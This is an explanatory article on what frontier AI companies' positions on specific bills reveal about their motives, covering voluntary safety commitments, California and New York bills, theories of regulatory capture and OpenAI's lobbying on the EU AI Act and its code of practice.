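# What AI companies' positions on specific laws reveal about their incentives

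## What AI companies promised, and how their positions on laws are recorded

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their leaders have often said that they welcome regulation. Between 2022 and 2026, the European Union negotiated its AI Act, and California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts considered bills on the most powerful models. In Washington, some politicians proposed federal rules while others tried to stop the states from making their own. A company's stance on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants than a general welcome. A bill has definitions, deadlines and fines, and a company can favour regulation in general while asking lawmakers to remove each part that would burden it.

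Five frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, appear in most of these disputes. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude and has a reputation for caution. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is best known in AI for Llama, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon also matter because they develop their own models and are large investors, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

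### Two rounds of promises

The companies made voluntary commitments, public safety promises that no law enforces, before any American state had a law on frontier models. President Biden brought seven of them to the White House in July 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, these were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

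1. have staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, which means trying to make them do harm, with attention to weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
2. work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. guard the weights of unreleased models against theft, including theft by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-made audio and images;
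6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and its safety tests;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The last two commitments would be hard to break. The others have more content, but where they mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments involved third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023).

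The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so on paper they treated their promises as a placeholder for law. This does not oblige them to back any given bill, since a bill may go further than the promises or be badly designed, but it makes it harder to explain an objection to writing the same promise into law.

Companies made a second round of promises at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including all five developers above and companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. They reaffirmed most of the White House list and added a promise that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework explains which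 dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight clauses. Companies would assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (clause I). They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable (II), explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds (III), and state what happens if a model crosses one (IV). They would keep improving these practices (V), assign people and money to them (VI), and be open about them unless that would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information (VII). They would also explain how outsiders help check their work (VIII).

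Clause IV contains the strongest promise in either text, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot bring the risk below the threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. Clause VIII is weaker still, because companies need only explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could meet it by reporting that none are.

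Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said that the Seoul text "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Companies have continued to sign voluntary agreements alongside the laws. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed a new one with President Trump in September 2026, on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

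### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks them down into nine elements, which together form a chain of if-then rules. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published no framework.

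The company starts with threat models, which are plausible ways a model could lead to catastrophe. The usual ones are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The company sets a capability threshold for each. It then tests its models at stated times and tries to elicit their full capabilities, so that the results do not understate the danger. When a model reaches a threshold, the company tightens security around the weights and restricts what users can get the model to do. If those safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release or, under some frameworks, stops development. The two remaining elements cover who oversees the process and how the company may revise the document.

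Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" threshold, which a model would reach if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

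In its December 2025 comparison, METR found all nine elements in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found six in xAI's, which lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out full capabilities in testing, and a timetable for tests. Companies can also rewrite these documents at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so Anthropic has since replaced the version METR compared.

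### Five kinds of legal duty

A bill can turn promises like these into law in several ways, some much more burdensome for companies than others. Disclosure duties are the least burdensome. They require a company to publish its framework, describe its test results or report incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, consists mostly of such duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) stressed in its analysis of the bill that the state sets no particular standard for the disclosures; developers explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A large developer must also comply with the framework it has published or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

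Third-party audits and independent evaluations are easy to confuse. Auditors check whether a company does what its own framework says, while evaluators test the model itself and the danger it poses. If a company sets its thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them, an auditor could certify perfect compliance even though the model can help someone build a weapon. An evaluator could find that ability and still have no breach to report, because the company followed its framework. Auditors need records and interviews with staff, while evaluators need access to the model, ideally with some safeguards off, and specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer.

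Clause VIII of the Seoul commitments lists model risk and adherence to the framework as separate things for outsiders to look at. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties for evaluation and to report how far they were involved. A developer could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that they were not involved at all.

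Under government-set standards, a public body decides which precautions are good enough. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. A blocking power goes further and lets a government body or court stop a model's release or use. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, falls somewhere between the two. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that a developer could not have released a model if its own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer's tests, rather than an official's decision, would have triggered the ban.

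Liability, the fifth kind, determines who pays after a harm. A liability shield instead protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. Fines are separate from liability because a state can impose them before anyone is harmed, such as when a company fails to file a report. A state can use such fines to enforce any of the other duties.

The voluntary commitments cover these five kinds very unevenly. They include many disclosure pledges and briefly address outside checking. The Seoul pledge to halt gives each company a form of blocking power, but only over itself. Neither text authorizes a government to set a binding standard or stop a release, and neither creates liability.

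### Where a company's position can be found

Signed letters to legislators and testimony at hearings are the strongest evidence of a company's position. They are dated, they usually name the bill, and the best of them list the changes the company wants, which an observer can compare with the final text. Blog posts are nearly as good when they commit the company to something definite, but a general call for "thoughtful regulation" commits it to very little. Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 in a blog post, and the committee's analysis quotes almost the same words from Anthropic's formal submission.

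Federal lobbying disclosures in the United States show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists raised, but companies need not state which side they took. Documents that journalists obtain can be the most revealing source because nobody wrote them for the public, but whether they become public depends on luck. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and grades companies on safety, relied partly on such reporting by *TIME* when it recorded that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. It found no public information on that law for Anthropic or xAI, which could mean that they did not lobby or that no one obtained the documents.

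Trade associations, which lobby for their member companies, are the hardest source to interpret. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 doesn't list OpenAI, Google or Meta as supporting or opposing the bill. It does list the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which jointly asked for changes. Google belongs to TechNet, which is good evidence that Google helped pay for opposition to the bill. It is weaker evidence that Google wanted the changes TechNet asked for, because an association's members may disagree.

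Election spending is some evidence of how much a company cares, because it is costly. Terms.Law (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as investing in state lawmaking partly through "dueling super PAC networks", groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns. But the money goes for or against candidates, who take positions on many bills, so it is weaker evidence of a company's position on any one of them.

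### Conditional support, silence and late endorsement

Many companies take a position between support and opposition. "Support if amended" means that a company will back a bill once lawmakers make the changes it lists. "Oppose unless amended" means that it will work against the bill until they do. The Association of California School Administrators' *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010) defines the second label as seeking the bill's defeat unless lawmakers address the association's concerns. Two companies could ask for identical changes under these two labels and still act differently. If lawmakers refuse the changes, only the opponent has committed to fighting the bill. If lawmakers make them, the supporter will back the bill, but the opponent may only stop fighting it.

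Some California Senate committees record conditional opposition but not conditional support. Under the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff list "oppose unless amended" as opposition in their analyses and leave out "support if amended." Another committee's rule, in the California Senate's *Position Letters* (2020), does the same and also counts "letters of concern" as no position. A third committee, under the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, lists no conditional positions. Anyone who counts names in these analyses will therefore tend to find more opponents than supporters among companies whose views are equally conditional.

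A letter may also have no label stating the company's position. Anthropic (2024) headed its letter of 23 July on SB 1047 "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". Four weeks later, after legislators had adopted many of its changes, Anthropic (2024) sent a second letter with only the bill's number in the heading. The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and added, "However, we are not certain of this". The Future of Life Institute coded this as cautious support, but a stricter reader could code it as neutral without contradicting the letter.

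Late endorsements are harder to interpret. Once a bill has lost the parts a company disliked, or looks certain to pass, the company gives up little by supporting it and earns goodwill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last round of amendments, when the audit requirement had already been removed. Anthropic said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and preferred disclosure to "prescriptive technical mandates". Either or both of these reasons could explain the endorsement, and the date doesn't show which. What the company asked for while the bill could still be changed is a better guide. The lists of positions can also be out of date, because, as the Assembly committee warned, some groups might not have had time to update theirs after the September changes.

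Observers disagree about OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August 2025, the company's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom about state AI rules without naming the bill. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked that companies count as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' conduct on safety, recorded OpenAI as opposed. The Future of Life Institute entered "No public stance" on SB 53 and filed the letter under preemption, the question of whether federal law should override state law. The New Republic counted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who had opposed California's efforts to regulate AI. AI Lab Watch and the institute both registered in support of the bill, so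 political sympathies do not explain why their records differ.

The institute's table is also inconsistent in how it attributes trade associations' positions to their members. It recorded TechNet's opposition to SB 53 as Google's. But it listed Meta as "No public stance", even though Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also registered as "oppose unless amended". On New York's RAISE Act, the institute had counted the same association's opposition as Meta's.

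In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) sent Newsom a letter supporting a bill about children and companion chatbots, with the bill's number and the word "SUPPORT" in the subject line. The 2025 letter had neither, so OpenAI's silence on SB 53 was probably deliberate, whether it reflected quiet opposition or a wish to stay out of the fight. The most cautious entry that still keeps the important facts is that OpenAI registered no position on SB 53 and, a month before the legislature's final vote, asked the governor for another way to comply.

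## Why a company might ask to be regulated

A company that endorses a bill may be worried about its own technology. It may also expect the bill to hurt competitors more than itself, to head off a stricter law, to improve its image, or to spare it from complying with several different laws. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what a company will do while lawmakers can still change the bill.

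### A race that no company can leave alone

The most public-spirited explanation is that competition stops companies from being as careful as they would like. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. Testing a system thoroughly, or delaying it until it is safe, takes time and money. If the first company to release a new kind of system gains a lasting lead, a careful company loses to a hasty one, so each spends less on safety than it would if it could count on the others to be careful. A law that binds all of them removes the disadvantage of being careful. The argument assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers often do better.

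*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race to build AI in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another. The last finding suggests that a disclosure law could make a race more dangerous if it revealed how far along each company was.

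Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, cites competition among AI developers to justify a weaker promise. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. This argument is convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down. But a company that believes the argument should also support laws that force every frontier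 developer, itself included, to take expensive precautions, and outsiders can check whether it does.

It should also want those laws to cover the models themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it to a particular use. In that model, suitable safety standards for both companies improve safety and performance compared with no rules, but weak standards for the adapter alone can reduce safety. A developer that asks lawmakers to regulate only the uses of AI therefore fits this explanation poorly.

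### Costs that fall harder on competitors

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would use it to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. States tended to set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks competed less. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

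Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Stigler did not think large companies always got what they wanted. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%.

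A company can profit from a regulation without controlling the regulator. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market with one dominant company and many small ones. A rule that raises the small companies' production costs leads them to produce less, so the price rises. The dominant company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. A mandatory product standard, for example, might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, showed that companies can all profit from a rule that raises their own costs, if it adds most to the cost of the last units produced, which set the price. Because a rule can also benefit both consumers and a group of producers, as they warned, a bill is not necessarily bad just because a company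 would profit from it.

The theory only partly fits AI laws. Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it gives companies already in the market little reason to raise prices, but it may still keep new companies out. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, examines such costs, which earlier theory had mostly left aside. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval, where large companies can bear the expense of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones.

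But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to publish a document about it, and a bill that exempts small developers doesn't burden them at all. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals would more plausibly support rules that cause delay or forbid a rival's way of doing business. For example, a duty to control what people do with a model after release would hurt Meta, which lets anyone download Llama, much more than a company that runs its models on its own computers.

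### Accepting a mild law to avoid a strict one

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent regulation by restraining themselves. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign for stricter limits, which takes time and money. If the companies have cut enough, consumers would gain too little from a campaign to make it worthwhile. This strategy works in more cases when companies coordinate. If campaigning takes very little time and money, the cuts needed to prevent it may be too expensive for the companies.

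Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence that companies cut pollution voluntarily when they face a threat of regulation. They studied seventeen toxic chemicals whose release no law then limited. American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the study used as a measure of the threat of regulation. In their model, voluntary cuts can leave both consumers and companies better off than a political fight would. However, the model assumes that companies cannot reverse these cuts, whereas AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks at any time.

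Modest promises can also directly weaken the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek much stricter rules when they learned of fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, especially if every company in an industry had joined.

Maxwell and colleagues did not model support for a mild law, but similar reasoning applies. The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose a bill would cost a company c, and a stricter law would cost it a further s. The stricter law has a probability p of passing if the bill fails and q if the bill passes. Without the bill, the company expects to lose ps. With it, the company expects to lose c + qs. It is better off with the bill when

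c < (p − q)s.

If s is $200 million, p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the right-hand side is $40 million. Even a company that dislikes all regulation would then gain from any bill that cost it less than $40 million.

This assumes the endorsement decides whether the bill passes. If the endorsement only makes passage somewhat more likely, the company still benefits from endorsing the same bills, but by less. If the bill is certain to pass anyway, the company gains only goodwill by endorsing it.

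Rivals bear costs too, which changes the threshold. Suppose their burden under the bill would earn the company g in extra profit, and their burden under the stricter law would earn it a further h. The condition becomes

c < g + (p − q)(s − h).

With g at $15 million and h at zero, the company gains from any bill costing under $55 million. Raising h to $50 million makes the stricter law less of a threat and lowers the limit to $45 million. If h is larger than s, the company would profit from the stricter law and has a reason to campaign for it. If the bill doesn't change the stricter law's chances (p equals q), its only benefit to the company is the harm to rivals, so the company gains only when g is greater than c.

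The same arithmetic can explain why a company opposes a mild bill, since it may fear that a first law will make a second one easier to pass. If q were 0.4 instead of 0.1, and rivals' costs made no difference, the company would expect to lose $20 million from a bill that cost nothing to obey. Outsiders cannot observe a company's estimates of p and q, but they can see whether its support weakens after the stricter proposal fails.

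### Reputation, and laws that differ from place to place

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is one that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating. "We welcome regulation" is cheap talk. Supporting a named bill while its passage is in doubt is a costlier signal, and asking lawmakers to add an expensive duty is costlier still if they might agree. But even a costly signal shows only that a company sincerely wants the law, possibly in order to hurt a rival.

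Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy experts about companies' influence. One expert gave "to look good" as a motive for supporting regulation. In another interview, the possibility came up that large companies support regulation when a competitor is doing something unpopular, for example with people's private data. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

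The wish for a single rule is the most ordinary of the five motives. A company that sells the same model everywhere would rather not write different reports for California, New York and Brussels. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how thirteenth-century London weavers secured a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth in the realm must have the same dimensions. London already used those dimensions, so any cost of changing would have fallen on weavers elsewhere. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may likewise want their existing practices made law, which would spare them new expense and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

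A uniform rule can be strict or weak, so a good way to test whether a company objects to state laws because they differ is to see if it would accept a national law as demanding as the strictest of them.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI companies

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, was surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of expensive ones. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars on Sundays because they sell more illegal liquor when bars are closed. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds. Each group helps the other, and politicians can present the result as a moral cause. In AI policy, both kinds of supporter may work for the same company. A safety researcher and a sales director can back the same bill for unrelated reasons, and the company's letter to the legislature will probably give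 the researcher's reasons.

Several features make AI prone to regulatory capture, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid change, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few of them. But researchers who have studied the industry mostly describe companies trying to weaken rules. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024, none with people then working for developers of general-purpose models. Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none, and the use of AI rules to affect competition came up in only three interviews. An executive at a think tank doubted that companies were seeking such an advantage, since they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, but that reason no longer holds. An economist argued, still persuasively, that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a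 billion dollars.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The articles came from moments of political conflict, so they may overstate how often companies resist regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because companies might capture it, observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. Economic theory supports critics who accuse OpenAI of wanting a regulatory "moat", but little of this evidence does so far.

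A company can weaken a law without defeating it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that when regulation is too vague, regulators are very likely to defer to standards the industry proposes. A company that wants weak rules might therefore welcome a broad duty to "manage risk" and object only when lawmakers try to define that duty.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies these arguments to a company's choices during a legislative fight. The predictions are tendencies, since a company may have several motives.

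| Motive | Timing | Duties it supports | Amendments it seeks | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about a race | Early, even with no stricter bill in prospect | Expensive duties for every frontier developer, such as independent evaluation or government power to block a release | Closes gaps, including ones that benefit the company | Publicly disagrees with an association that opposes the bill |
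| Raising rivals' costs | Before rivals catch up | Licences, or duties that it already meets and rivals do not | Extends the bill to smaller developers or to downloadable models | Avoids associations to which the rivals belong |
| Heading off stricter rules | When a stricter law looks likely | Disclosure and other cheap duties | Removes audits, blocking power and liability | Works through them, because the whole industry must look responsible |
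| Reputation | After bad publicity, or once passage looks certain | General principles and popular causes | Asks for little in public and more in private | Lets them oppose the bill in its place |
| One uniform rule | When several governments are about to act | Any duty that is the same everywhere | Aligns definitions, overrides local laws, or gives credit for obeying another law | Works through them, because members share the problem |

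A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other interviewees said the largest members may have more control over what the associations do.

Many of the predictions overlap. Suppose a company endorses a disclosure law shortly before the final vote, after legislators have removed an audit requirement. If the company is worried about a race, it might think the law is better than nothing. If it already publishes a safety framework, it might want its rivals to do the same. The law might also reduce the pressure on legislators to pass a stricter one, and the endorsement would earn the company good publicity whatever its motive. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 at about that stage. OpenAI's letter to Newsom is just as ambiguous, since it is consistent both with wanting uniform rules and with wanting lighter ones.

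A company's behaviour over several bills reveals more about its motives than its position on one. If it keeps supporting a law after the threat of a stricter one has gone, it was probably not just trying to avoid the stricter one. If it asks for an audit requirement that would burden it as much as its competitors, it is unlikely to be seeking an advantage over them. But a request for a new duty is weaker evidence if the company knows legislators will refuse, because it risks little by asking.

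## The EU AI Act and its code of practice, 2022–2026

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee how he would regulate companies like his own. Senator John Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, and Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* records Altman's three proposals, all of which go well beyond disclosure. He would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

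Altman qualified the proposal in two ways. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government only to "consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone would not let an agency stop a release. At the hearing, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need licences. He had in mind systems closer to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and he said these might take a long time to develop. Congress had no licensing bill close to passing, so OpenAI risked little by making the proposal. The EU, however, had a bill that could have covered products OpenAI was already selling.

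### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A model like GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is hard to classify this way because one customer may use it to write poems and another to rank job candidates. During 2022, legislators debated whether the developer of such a general-purpose system should itself have to meet the high-risk requirements.

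In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Three of its employees had met Commission officials that June. The meeting and the paper became public when *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents that *TIME* had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

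OpenAI's main request was to change an exemption from the high-risk requirements. Under a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, a developer could avoid those requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward developers for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt any developer that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took "reasonable" measures against it. The objection was sound, but under OpenAI's wording, a developer that knew its customers were misusing a model could keep the exemption as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. OpenAI did not propose any outside check on those measures.

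OpenAI made three other requests:

- Legislators should drop an amendment from Parliament that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. Another article already required companies to disclose that content came from AI.
- Companies should be able to update a system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. They would have to reverse an update that turned out to threaten health, safety or rights.
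- The high-risk categories for education and employment should cover only uses with a material effect on someone's opportunities, so that drafting a job advertisement or an exam question would not count.

The company also wanted officials to be able to add newly discovered high-risk uses to the list quickly, which could have increased its own burden.

Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, and much of it matched what OpenAI had asked for. This version omitted the amendment on human-like text and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It instead set out a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions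 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

OpenAI replied that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers", that it had commented on an early draft, and that it supported the EU's goals. The Commission's record of the June meeting partly supports this. According to the record, OpenAI's staff wanted to know how they could help, but also worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A request from policymakers explains why OpenAI wrote to the officials, but not why it asked for lighter duties.

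The match between the paper and Parliament's text doesn't prove that one caused the other, because more powerful lobbyists wanted much the same thing. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta also opposed strict obligations and sought exemptions for open-source systems. Even the US government warned the EU that risk-management duties for all general-purpose developers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). In its entry on OpenAI, the institute says the company also tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability, but neither request appears in the 2022 paper or in Perrigo's article.

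### The threat to leave

Altman made the disagreement public in London on 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, when he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. TIME reported that he objected mainly to the high-risk category, which, as then worded, might still have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By that Friday, Altman had written that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

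The two positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted the United States to license future models and the EU not to overburden existing ones. But if that distinction were the whole explanation, his support for licensing should have grown as models became more capable, and it shrank. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a statement that Fortune (2025) contrasted with his proposal of two years earlier. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

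### France, Germany and the general-purpose models

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) observed in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised EU legislators. By the autumn of 2023, negotiators for Parliament and the Council were moving towards a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected it, arguing that the danger lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers write codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first.

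The AI developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied for this position. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. The governments also had an industrial reason. Their countries' AI companies had far less money than OpenAI or Google, so the fixed costs of compliance would have been harder for them to bear.

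The weakness of the argument is that rules for applications alone would put the duty on the companies least able to carry it out, since a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot find or remove a danger inside it. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, has no practical way to test whether the underlying model can help design a pathogen. The developer can test for this before anyone else has access to the model.

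Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for a few models. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral's appeal to European independence had served an American company.

The Act became law in 2024 and has two tiers for general-purpose models. All developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a line that probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had crossed when negotiators agreed on it. The developer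 of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

A developer must notify the Commission that it has such a model, but it doesn't need permission to release it. In that respect the Act is milder than the licensing scheme Altman had proposed. The Commission can still block a model after release by restricting it or ordering its withdrawal from the market.

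### The code of practice

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Act kept the French and German idea of a code but backed it with binding duties and fines.

The final code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it turns much of what companies promised at Seoul into a procedure that a regulator can inspect. A company writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For every such model, the company must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;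 cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other dangers, set levels of risk in advance, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must act, for instance by withholding or restricting the model. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

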